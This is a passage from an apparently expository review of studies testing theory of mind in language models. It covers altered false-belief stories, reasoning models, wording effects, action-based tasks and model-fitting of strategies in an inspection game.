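Kosinski suggested that models might fail such stories because they don't understand transparency, just as poor children once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. These results count against that explanation for GPT-4, since stating that anyone could see inside made no difference. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, still attribute many of the errors to limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. But the addition that helped most was about what Anna recognized. People who see ice cream through a clear container normally know that it is ice cream, which is as much a fact about minds as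 about containers. Pi and colleagues also consider inferring what people know from what they see a crucial part of theory of mind.

The 90% score is limited evidence too. GPT-4 was evidently not just repeating the label, since it could use the story's statement that Anna recognizes the contents to override it. But that statement leaves little to infer about what she knows, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4 could work this out for itself.

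Hu and colleagues object more generally that the complications added to altered stories may test general reasoning more than theory of mind. People may find these complications difficult too. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on a range of tests, and Pi and colleagues point out that the people also did relatively badly when the container was transparent.

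In the same study, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but struggled to detect faux pas, while Meta's Llama 2 detected them better than people did. Strachan and colleagues then changed the stories to vary how likely it was that the character held the relevant belief, and found that Llama 2's advantage was illusory. It may have come from a bias towards saying that people don't know things, which is usually right in a story about an unintended insult. GPT-4 made mistakes because it avoided committing to a conclusion, not because it couldn't infer what the speaker knew.

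### Stories the models may already know

To reduce the risk that his test stories were in the models' training data, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write new stories in August 2021. He then tested models trained on data from before September 2021. Strachan and colleagues took many of their tests from earlier work, and Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that these tests were probably in GPT-4's training data.

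Publishing altered stories creates the same problem. Ullman chose not to provide a systematic way of generating more of them, because a model could train on the results until it passed, and nobody would know what it had learned. Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for a company's repeated updating of its model on new test items. This is like adding missed problems to the stored table in their multiplication example.

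New names and objects don't fully solve this, because a model can also learn the plot. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, therefore want tests with radically different patterns. They also expect familiarity to cause mistakes, because a model trained on false-belief stories might infer a false belief wherever the plot looks similar. If a model did this in a story with a transparent container, they would take it as a sign of explicit training. But GPT-4's answers about Anna suggest that a model could also make this mistake without any special training, because it fails to connect looking with recognizing.

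### New versions for reasoning models

Ullman's stories had been public for years when Ian de Haan and two colleagues wrote new ones for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote one story for each of his eight changes and reported scores for seven. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude), as well as Claude with its reasoning turned off. A model got full marks only if both its answer and its explanation were right.

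On five of the changes, the reasoning models averaged between 81% and 100%. Claude scored 100% on these with reasoning and 70% without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label for it, and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

Nearly every model failed on the other two changes. In both versions, Adu leaves a flower in one place, and Lin moves it while he is out. In one version the containers are transparent, and in the other Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. The reasoning models averaged 13% with the transparent containers and 0% with the flower on top. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the room to realize that Adu will see the flower when he returns.

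The stories themselves may be partly at fault, though. In Ullman's version with the cat on the box, John looks around the room. The new stories don't mention Adu looking around, and they end with the statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. "On the chest" is a reasonable answer to where he will look as he comes through the door. Familiarity with the task may also have contributed, since Claude's summary of its reasoning describes the story as "a classic false belief task".

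De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the models more robust but probably did not give them a fundamentally new form of theory-of-mind reasoning. Claude's scores support the first part, although they come from only a few stories. The second part relies on a different study, which found that training models to reason mostly helps them find answers they could already reach. To check this for theory of mind, researchers could give the version of a model from before this training the same question many times and see whether it ever answers correctly. De Haan and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it, and turning off Claude's reasoning can't replace it because that doesn't undo the training.

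They also reproduce another paper's scores on a reworded version of ToMi. These scores, from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, complicate the case for robustness. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and o3-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable effort.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
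| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning effort barely changed o3-mini's average, because the model lost as much on true-belief questions as it gained on false-belief ones. A model that always assumed the character was wrong would score 100% on false-belief questions and 0% on true-belief ones, and o3-mini moved towards that pattern as it reasoned more. By contrast, another OpenAI reasoning model, o1, improved from 37% to 49% on true-belief questions between low and high effort, while its false-belief score stayed close to 100%.

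### When reasoning lowers the score

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three existing tests. These are the results for two of the families:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 69.4% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
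| ToMATO | 78.2% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 76.3% | 80.1% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

With reasoning, the other model families tested also did better on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states, and worse on ToMATO. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed. OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% of Hi-ToM right at its lowest reasoning effort but only 69.3% at its highest.

Gong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that long deliberation causes models to make mistakes on difficult questions, since wrong answers tended to be longer. The other is that reasoning models try to justify one of the listed options instead of working out the answer. When Gong and colleagues removed the options from Hi-ToM, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1%, while the non-reasoning Qwen3-8B got slightly worse.

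A limit on output length may explain some of this. For models that supported a limit, Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text, typically about four characters each in English), or roughly 8,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, and some may have been cut off before the model gave an answer. That would also help explain why the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped it early and made it answer.

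Hi-ToM is also poor at detecting a loss of mentalizing, because a model can answer most of its questions with a rule about who left first. The lower scores on ToMATO are more concerning, since Zhong and colleagues found no strong shortcut in it, but the differences are small. These results don't directly contradict those of de Haan and colleagues, because reasoning could make a model less likely to err on altered stories but less accurate on some ordinary questions.

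### The effect of the word "thinks"

In all eight of Ullman's altered stories, davinci-003 assigned the wrong answer a higher probability after "believes" or "thinks" than after the other prompt. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examined the effect of such wording much more systematically, using 192 passages that Sean Trott and colleagues published in 2023.

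In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. The passages come from 12 basic stories, each with four features that vary:

- David either sees Marta move the wine or is out at the time.
- The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".
- Either the garage or the fridge is the first place mentioned.
- Either the garage or the fridge is the last place mentioned.

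This makes 12 × 2⁴ = 192 passages. Each place appears twice in every passage, so a model can't succeed by choosing the more frequent one. Rivière and colleagues count an answer as right if the model assigns a higher probability to the correct place than to the other as the continuation.

They chose two families of models, Olmo 2 and Pythia, whose developers had released copies saved throughout training. Larger models did better only if they had also trained on a large amount of text. The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens and performed at chance regardless of size. The Olmo 2 models trained on about four to five trillion tokens. The smallest, with one billion parameters, benefited little from this, but those with 7 and 13 billion improved towards the end of the first stage of training.

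The 13-billion-parameter model did best overall, and it was also among the best in a separate study of 41 models on the same passages. But the wording of the last sentence affected its answers more than what David had seen did. The table gives the percentage of passages in which the model favoured the original location, such as the garage, averaged over copies saved throughout the first part of training.

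| | "David thinks the wine is in the" | "David goes to get the wine from the" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move (garage is right) | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David saw the move (fridge is right) | 49.7% | 21.9% |

Using "thinks" raised the percentage by 38 points when David had missed the move and by 28 points when he had seen it. Missing the move raised the percentage by only 18 points when the passage used "thinks" and by 8 points when it didn't. These averages include early copies that had learned very little. By the end of this training, the model did slightly better than chance when David had missed the move and the passage did not use "thinks".

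People often say that someone "thinks" something when the belief may be wrong, so a model could learn to associate the word with an out-of-date location. It would then answer correctly when David missed the move and incorrectly when he saw it. The false-belief passages without "thinks" are therefore the best test of mentalizing, because the wording gives no hint that David is wrong. Later training, first on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers, made the 13-billion-parameter model much better on these passages but did not remove the effect of "thinks" on the true-belief passages.

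Rivière and colleagues also tested the last of Ullman's changes, which asks about the character who moved the object. Marta always knows that the wine is in the fridge, but when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model favoured the garage. The only other model to make this mistake was the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters. Since most of the weaker models avoided the mistake, it probably comes from something the larger model had learned about the word "thinks" rather than from a general lack of ability.

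The model also favoured the garage more strongly for Marta when David had missed the move, although David's ignorance should not affect what Marta knows. In the statistical analysis, "thinks" had more than twice the effect of David's ignorance, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Other questions tested whether the model could follow the events. It learned to report where the object was at the start and end before it did well on questions about beliefs, as one would expect if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events. It could also identify who had moved the object, but it tended to name the wrong character when asked who had put it in its original place. It would therefore answer that Marta had put the wine in the garage.

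That is hard to reconcile with mentalizing, since David expects to find the wine in the garage because he put it there. A model that gets his belief right but names Marta as the one who put the wine there has probably reached the answer some other way. Alternatively, the model may track who did what but fail to use this information when answering the direct question.

### Separating access from belief

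A model that treats characters as always wrong, repeats labels, or relies on the word "thinks" would fail at least one of these altered stories. But a model that passed them all could still be using the last rule in the table about Sam, that she knows the contents if she looked or someone told her, and otherwise believes the label. The usual changes give a character more information or take some away, so the rule still gives the answer that matches the character's belief.

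To separate the explanations, a story has to give Sam access to the contents and still leave her mistaken about them. For example, the bag could be transparent and the popcorn coated so thickly in chocolate that it looks like truffles. Sam has seen what is inside, so the rule gives "popcorn", but she would tell her friend that she had found truffles. Alternatively, a cousin known for practical jokes could truthfully tell her that a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn. The rule again gives "popcorn", but Sam might well believe the label. A sceptic could extend the rule to cover how things look to Sam and whom she trusts, but it would then come very close to describing what she believes.

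## Tests that ask for an action instead of a description

However a researcher alters the story about Sam and her popcorn, the model only has to describe what she thinks. Language models were trained on an enormous number of such descriptions, and in Rivière and colleagues' experiment the word "thinks" alone changed their answers. Some evaluators therefore have the model choose an action that depends on what someone believes, and score that action. Animal researchers also had to rely on actions, because a chimpanzee can't report what its rival knows, so they watched whether the chimpanzee went for the food.

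Testing actions also matters in practice, because an assistant that correctly says a user is unaware of a danger, and then acts as if the user knew, is not much help. But an action can have a lower-level explanation too, so these tests need as much scrutiny as tests that ask for a description.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

*SimpleToM* was an early sign that models may not use what they say about mental states. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of mouldy Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so the model has to infer that nobody can see through the can. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

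| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-4o scored 15%, so far below chance that it must usually have judged the characters as if they knew what the reader knows. It made the same mistake in a story about a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked to think step by step, it predicted that her neighbour would alert animal control, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

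The near-perfect scores on the first question are less impressive than they look because the main character is unaware in every story, so "no" is always the right answer. A model inclined to say that people don't know things would do well without considering Mary at all, and Llama 2 may have had this bias in the faux pas test. The low scores on the other questions show that models do not apply what they said about Mary, but not that they had attributed ignorance to her. A control in which Mary opens the can would help settle this.

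Models improve when the prompt includes their own answer about what the character knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42.2% on the judgments. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports that a reminder raised the behaviour score of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.9% to 63.2%. This suggests models can sometimes use a belief but fail to do so unprompted. But a reminder that Mary is unaware also points rather directly to the option that suits an unaware person.

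Showing Llama an example question with its answer raised the behaviour score about as much, to 66.0%. This result is even harder to interpret, because the right action is always the one an unaware person would take, and the example may have revealed this pattern. With the example, Llama's score on the judgments fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, which would be surprising if it had become better at using beliefs in general.

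### Predicting an opponent and beating one

A prediction that Mary will pay still describes Mary. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict what others will do, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. People who can predict what someone will do normally take it into account when they act, so psychologists seldom need to test the two abilities separately. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume the same of language models.

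Their simplest example is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move every time. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much less a player earns than the best possible player would:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the player's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the best player's reward. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and earns 1 point a round. Someone who chooses at random earns 0 on average, so their regret is 1 per round.

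| Player | Correct predictions of the opponent's move | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played about as well as someone choosing at random. Random play is sensible against an unknown opponent because it can't be exploited, but it is pointless against one who never changes. Better predictions would not have solved the problem. When Riemer and colleagues told the later Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play, it still had a regret of 0.238 per round.

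The DeepSeek model had the opposite problem, playing very well but predicting badly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind the "knowing-doing gap", but the DeepSeek result shows that a model can also be better at acting than at predicting.

The learning program records which moves have worked and how often the opponent has made each one. It has no concept of a mind, yet it beat every model in the table except DeepSeek. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. They say that an agent can have functional theory of mind without an explicit model of anyone's mental states, and that a prediction can rest on something that merely correlates with what the other agent is considering. This view is reasonable for someone who wants a useful assistant, but it abandons the mentalizing criterion. Such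 a test can show that a model doesn't use what it predicts, but passing it is no evidence that the model attributes mental states.

### Plans that work for everyone

More recent models show a similar gap on harder tasks. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models a scheduling problem in which five people need to arrange five meetings, but only some of them have heard about changes to the calendars. The model had to state what each person believed about everyone's calendar, and separately produce the best schedule given what that person knew. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right but 309 of the schedules (68%). The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B got 227 schedules and 66 sets of beliefs right.

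Qwen could do this because the best schedule for someone with outdated information is usually also the best one in reality. Yin and colleagues found that giving everyone the schedule that was best in reality, regardless of what they knew, would have been right in 466 of 485 cases (96%). This world-state correlation, in a test that asks for a plan, is stronger than most of the shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues found in written tests.

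Only the other 19 cases can distinguish the two approaches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19 right, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and Qwen3.5-9B got none. These cases come from only six scheduling problems, so the exact scores mean little. But Qwen's 227 correct schedules are poor evidence that it considered what anyone knew.

A model can also fail to act for reasons unrelated to beliefs. In a second task, the models directed people around a house to collect objects. When Yin and colleagues supplied everyone's beliefs, Qwen3.5-9B correctly predicted where a given person would look for an object in 216 of 218 cases. Yet with the same help it completed only 1 of 40 household tasks, and in 35 of them it never assigned anyone a job. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a comparable problem in 16 models that process both images and text. Most could not produce a coherent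 nonverbal signal, so their poor coordination is weak evidence about whether they understood their partners.

### "Can you open the window?"

Lombardi and Lenci designed their action test to exclude world-state correlations. They used Concordia, a framework in which a language model plays each character in a simulated scene. Each character has a separate memory containing goals, a location, beliefs and a randomly generated personality. A scene ends with one character, the speaker, making a remark that the other, the listener, could take literally or not. The model then chooses the listener's next action from four options.

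There were 200 simulations, 40 for each of five tasks. The remarks included indirect requests, suggestions, refusals and threats, as well as sarcasm, hyperbole and rhetorical questions. Lombardi and Lenci reason that different interpretations lead to different actions, so a listener's action shows how it understood the remark. Their companion study, *What Do You Mean?* (2025), tests the interpretations directly.

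They say that the speaker's responses follow directly from world-state correlations, while the listener has to reason about "language, context, intentions, beliefs, and desires". Only the listener's task would then meet the mentalizing criterion.

The main example is the question "Can you open the window?", asked in a room where the window's handle is broken. The five tasks differ in who knows that it is broken.

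| Task | Speaker knows about the handle | Listener knows about the handle | Listener's information about what the speaker knows | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | None | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 2 | Yes | No | None | Try to open it |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | None | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 4 | No | Yes | The speaker doesn't know | Presumably the same as in task 1 |
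| 5 | Yes | Yes | The speaker knows | Treat it as a real question about whether the window can be opened despite the handle |

In the first four tasks, the listener should understand the question as a request. In task 5, the listener knows that the speaker is aware of the problem, so a request to open the window as usual would be odd, and the literal meaning makes more sense.

### What the listener needs to know

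A listener can pass tasks 1 to 3 without considering the speaker's beliefs. It only needs the rule "if I know that the handle is broken, say so, and otherwise try the window." Lombardi and Lenci themselves attribute the expected response in task 2 to the listener's own belief that the window opens. The listener does have to recognize "Can you open the window?" as a request, but the phrasing is so common that it can do this by convention alone.

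The expected response in task 2 depends on the listener misunderstanding the speaker. The speaker knows that the handle is broken, so the question may well be literal, but the listener cannot find this out and tries to open the window. A listener that worked out what the speaker believed would give the wrong answer.

Separate memories don't help here, for the same reason they wouldn't help with the Sally-Anne story. A model playing the listener in task 2 can respond correctly by using everything in its prompt.

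The same rule also passes task 4 if the answer is the same as in task 1. Only task 5 requires something else, so the whole claim about the listener depends on the contrast between tasks 4 and 5. The contrast is good in principle because the listener knows the same thing about the handle in both tasks, and only the speaker's knowledge differs.

But the listener's memory states what the speaker knows, with sentences such as "Mark knows that Kyle knows that the window is broken", so the listener has to use a belief that the researchers have already attributed to the speaker. A model could do this with another rule, "take the question literally if the speaker knows about the problem." It would be much closer to mentalizing if the model worked out for itself why someone who knew about the handle would ask such a question. Success on task 5 alone couldn't show which of the two the model had done.

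Another difficulty with the contrast is that "No, the handle is broken" is a natural reply to both the request in task 4 and the literal question in task 5. The tasks can separate the two interpretations only if the four answer options distinguish them more clearly than people's replies usually do.

The listener's responses in the first three tasks follow from what it knows about the window, much as the speaker's supposedly do, so the distinction between speaker and listener doesn't hold for this example.

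### What the low scores can show

The model rarely chose the right action in any of the five tasks, and there was no clear pattern across them. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that it lacked abilities like theory of mind, and that the results support the hypothesis that models rely on memorized statistical patterns.

The first conclusion is reasonable for this model in this simulation, but low scores do not show that memorization was the cause. In the window example, a model following the rule about the listener's own knowledge would have passed at least three of the five tasks. If the other examples are similar, low scores are evidence against that rule as well as against mentalizing. Memorization would be more plausible if the model had made a particular mistake, such as trying to open the window in every task because people usually do what others ask. Lombardi and Lenci report how often the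 model was right, but not which wrong actions it chose.

The absence of a pattern is also weak evidence, because each category probably had only five examples per task, so one answer would change a score by 20 percentage points. They describe eight examples of each kind of remark and 40 examples per task, but eight examples of seven kinds would make 56. Their results have eight categories, because they list some requests from an earlier study separately, and 40 examples split evenly among eight categories would be five each.

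They tested only GPT-4o-mini, on 22 November 2024. It was a small model even then. On SimpleToM, it answered 93.0% of the questions about awareness correctly but only 40.6% of those about behaviour. So in their test, it might have understood the listener's situation and still chosen a bad action.

The second part of their experiment suggests another possible cause. After the characters acted, the model described the consequences and then rated how well they fitted the scene. Its average ratings never exceeded 2.11 out of 5. Two people checked the ratings, although Lombardi and Lenci acknowledge that asking a model to judge itself risks circularity. In one case, the model left a character's belief out of its summary of what had happened, and the consequences it then described no longer made sense. This failure to carry information from one step to the next could happen whether or not the information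 is about a mind.

### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the model a player in a game, teamed with B against C and D. In one round, B puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. The model learns that B will have to say what is in the bag, and that a correct answer will earn their team a point. The model can give up half a point to tell someone what a container holds or to ask someone, or it can pass without losing any points.

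Here the model should tell B about the ball. B would otherwise say "apple" and earn nothing, while telling B earns a point for half a point. If B had seen the switch, passing would earn the full point, and telling B would waste half of it. The game has four main tasks:

- deciding whether the model itself needs to ask, because it left the room while others stayed
- deciding whether B needs help, when B is either still in the room or has left and missed a change
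- deciding whether B needs help when B has left either way, but B's belief may still be true
- distinguishing a teammate, who deserves help, from an opponent

Always choosing the same action scores only 50% in each task, so the game avoids SimpleToM's problem, where the right answer is always the same. Models are also unlikely to have seen the exact wording in training. Ackerman searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens in total, and never found phrases such as "players start inside a room".

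Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment. The people did well on all four tasks, so the rules are at least clear enough to follow. According to Ackerman, models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance when they had to act without first writing out their reasoning, while some newer ones matched people at modelling others.

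Scores do not always rise with release date. In a table in the same paper, GPT-4o scores 90.0% on whether B needs help after leaving, while Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scores 76.7%. But that task has a shortcut. B is always inside the room when B knows the answer and always outside when B is wrong, so a model can get every case right by following the rule "tell B if B is outside".

The same rule gets only 50% when B is outside either way, and several models did little better than that:

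| Model, without written reasoning | B is inside and knows, or outside and wrong | B is outside, and either right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |

A rule about who is in the room explains the scores of most of these models reasonably well, but it does not explain GPT-5.2's. In some rounds an object leaves the container and later comes back, so the model has to compare what B last saw with what is there now, not just detect that something changed while B was away. This comparison could still be an access rule, but a much more demanding one.

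### Listing what everyone knows

A model might fail the game because it can't work out what players know or because it can't turn that knowledge into a good move. To separate these possibilities, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rules unchanged. These are the averages for seven fairly capable models, again without written reasoning:

| Task | With the story | With the list |
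|---|---|---|
| What the model itself knows | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether B knows | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether B's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

These models evidently understood the rules and could choose well in most cases once they had the list. With the story, their main difficulty was inferring, in a form they could act on, what the players knew based on the events.

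Weaker models mostly did not benefit from the list. GPT-4o-mini, the model in Lombardi and Lenci's study, scored 50% on whether B's belief was true or false, with or without the list. When Ackerman directly asked GPT-4o-mini what B believed was in the container, it was right 16% of the time, and all its wrong answers gave the actual contents. Its low score on a complicated test of actions is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

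Six of the seven capable models answered the same question about B's belief correctly 99.7% of the time on average. Some of the large apparent gap between the models' answers and their actions may come from comparing different situations. The questions covered only rounds in which B was wrong, but in the game the models did worst when they should have kept quiet, for example because B was already right.

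### What the model itself doesn't know

No model did much better than chance at judging its own knowledge without written reasoning. In a typical round, the model sees C put an apple in a box, then leaves the room while the others stay. Because the model will have to say what is in the box, and someone may have moved the apple while it was away, Ackerman counts asking B as the right action. Models usually chose to pass instead of asking.

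The scoring makes this harder to interpret. If the model assigns an 80% chance to the apple still being there, passing earns 0.8 points on average, whereas asking B earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Asking is the better choice only if the model's estimate is below 50%, so a player could know that it might be wrong and still sensibly pass. In one of the examples Ackerman reproduces, DeepSeek-R1 makes nearly this calculation before passing.

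However, the points cannot explain the whole result. The models also did badly when Ackerman asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake. Six models averaged 61.5% on this question, compared with 95.0% on the same question about B. They seem to have treated the story as complete, as a reader normally would, rather than as one player's limited view of events. This is the omniscient-reader problem again, except that the model has to recognize a gap in its own information.

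Written reasoning helped a lot. The best reasoning models were nearly perfect on all four tasks, and some matched people even when the task concerned their own knowledge. They did better when they wrote about the player as "I" instead of "you". They were also better at deciding when to lie to an opponent. A lie is worth half a point only if the opponent would otherwise answer correctly. Ackerman accepts that the models could have learned this from stories about deception.

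### Added events and added changes of belief

Ackerman also made the rounds harder in two ways. Some had extra events that did not further change what players knew or believed. Others had more of these changes. For example, moving an object while B is away can make B's belief false, and moving it back makes the belief true again. Ackerman compared the rounds with more changes to rounds that had the same number of events but fewer changes.

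Among models that could do the tasks without written reasoning, adding events had small and inconsistent effects on scores. Adding changes in what players knew or believed lowered the models' scores, at least for some kinds of change.

A purely surface account would not predict this. A model that relied on which words appeared close together should have done worse with extra events, because they add more names, objects and containers. And when two rounds have the same number of events, a model that only matches words or recalls similar stories has no obvious reason to do worse on the one in which B's belief changes more often. The pattern suggests that these models were tracking something related to what the players knew.

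The model need not have been tracking a belief. A model using the rule "B expects what B last saw" would also have more to keep track of whenever B missed a change. The difficulty may also have had nothing to do with B. Making B's belief false and then true again requires changing the contents of the container and then changing them back, so a model might struggle just because it has to follow the container more closely.

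Extra changes also lowered reasoning models' scores when they had to model others, but so did extra events, which sometimes seemed to confuse them. When the models had to judge their own knowledge, neither extra changes nor extra events clearly affected their scores. Ackerman takes this as tentative evidence that they solved that task without tracking mental states as the story unfolded.

A better comparison would keep the objects' movements the same and change only who was watching. Someone could move the apple from the bag to the box and back again, once with B in the room and once with B outside. B's belief would become false and then true again only in the second version. If models did worse only in that version, the difficulty would be in keeping track of B's belief, not the bag's contents.

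## Fitting rival explanations to the same responses

Ackerman scored each move in the game as right or wrong. Researchers can learn more from a long game by trying to predict every move, including the mistakes. They fit each rival explanation to the same moves, as with the belief model and the six heuristics, and compare the predictions.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted rival explanations to the responses of 251 people and 2,099 language-model agents in two games. An agent is one run of a model through a game, and all the agents came from only four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek chat model.

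### The inspection game

In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects, or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and otherwise earns nothing. Every participant played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that adapted to their choices, so it could exploit a predictable player. Someone who flipped a coin each round would win half the time on average, whatever the program did.

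Sohail and colleagues compared four strategies. The simplest is a fixed-rate player, who works with the same probability in every round and learns nothing.

A reward learner ignores the employer and keeps a value for each action. After each round, the value V of the action just taken moves towards the payoff R:

V ← V + η(R − V)

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far it moves.

A first-order player has a belief about the employer, namely the probability p that the employer will not inspect:

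p ← p + η(P − p)

Here P is 1 if the employer has just skipped an inspection and 0 otherwise. Working is worth 50 − 100p points more than shirking, so the player leans towards working whenever p is below one half.

A second-order player also considers what the employer expects. *The social brain*, a 2010 review, describes this as tracking the influence of one's own actions on the opponent. The equation gains a term:

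p ← p + η(P − p) + κ(Q − q)

Q is 1 if the player has just worked and 0 if not, and q is the player's estimate of how likely the employer thought the player was to work. Working more than the employer expected gives the employer a reason to inspect less, so p rises. The weight κ sets the strength of this effect, and at zero the strategy becomes first-order play. The player cannot observe q, so it is calculated from p, since an employer who seldom inspects presumably expects the player to work.

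### One round under each strategy

Suppose both actions start with a value of 25 points, p is 0.5, and η and κ are both 0.3. q is then 0.2 in Sohail and colleagues' equations. The employee works, the employer inspects, and the employee earns 50 points.

| Strategy | Calculation | What it favours next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | None | The same probability of working as before |
| Reward learning | Value of working = 25 + 0.3 × (50 − 25) = 32.5 | Work |
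| First-order play | p = 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35, so working is worth 15 points more | Work |
| Second-order play | p = 0.35 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.59, so working is worth 9 points less | Shirk |

The second-order player drops an action that has just succeeded, because the employer will now expect to see it more often. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats alternating choices in this game as a marker of theory of mind.

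The reward learner and the first-order player agree here, and in this game they always shift in the same direction. An action pays off exactly when it is the right reply to what the employer just did, so a payoff that raises the action's value also moves p in the action's favour. Only the size of the shift can therefore distinguish the reward learner, who ignores the employer, from the first-order player, who tracks the employer, which makes the comparison delicate.

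### Predicting an omitted choice

Second-order play can always fit the choices at least as closely as first-order play, because κ can be zero. AIC deals with this problem by charging for each parameter. Leave-one-out comparison instead tests whether the extra parameter helps to predict. A researcher omits one choice, fits the strategy to all the others, and notes the probability it gives to the omitted choice. The researcher does this for every choice (in practice, an approximation avoids thousands of separate fits) and combines the results:

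LOOIC = −2 × Σ ln Pr(choice i | all the other choices)

A lower score is better. If κ only fits noise in the data, including it lowers the predicted probability of the held-out choices and raises the score.

Second-order play had the best score for people, 12,236, which was 120 points better than the fixed-rate strategy. Over about 10,000 choices, that advantage is tiny: second-order play assigned people's actual choices a typical probability of 54.4%, compared with 54.1% for the fixed-rate strategy and 50% for random guessing. The advantage is probably real, at about 2.3 times its standard error, but most of what people did remained unpredictable. For GPT-5, the typical probability was 52.9% under the fixed-rate strategy and 57.2% under second-order play, an advantage of 29 times its standard error.

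These margins are over a player who learns nothing. For a claim about second-order beliefs, the more important rivals are strategies that learn without them, and these can fit people's behavior almost as well. Hsieh and colleagues gave the game to 122 people, some with brain damage, and fitted similar strategies to their choices and response times. They used BIC, a relative of AIC that usually penalizes each parameter more. The average BIC was 306.28 for second-order play, 307.42 for reward learning and 308.37 for first-order play. For a single person, the gap of 1.14 between second-order play and reward learning would amount to odds of less than two to one.

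### Which strategy won

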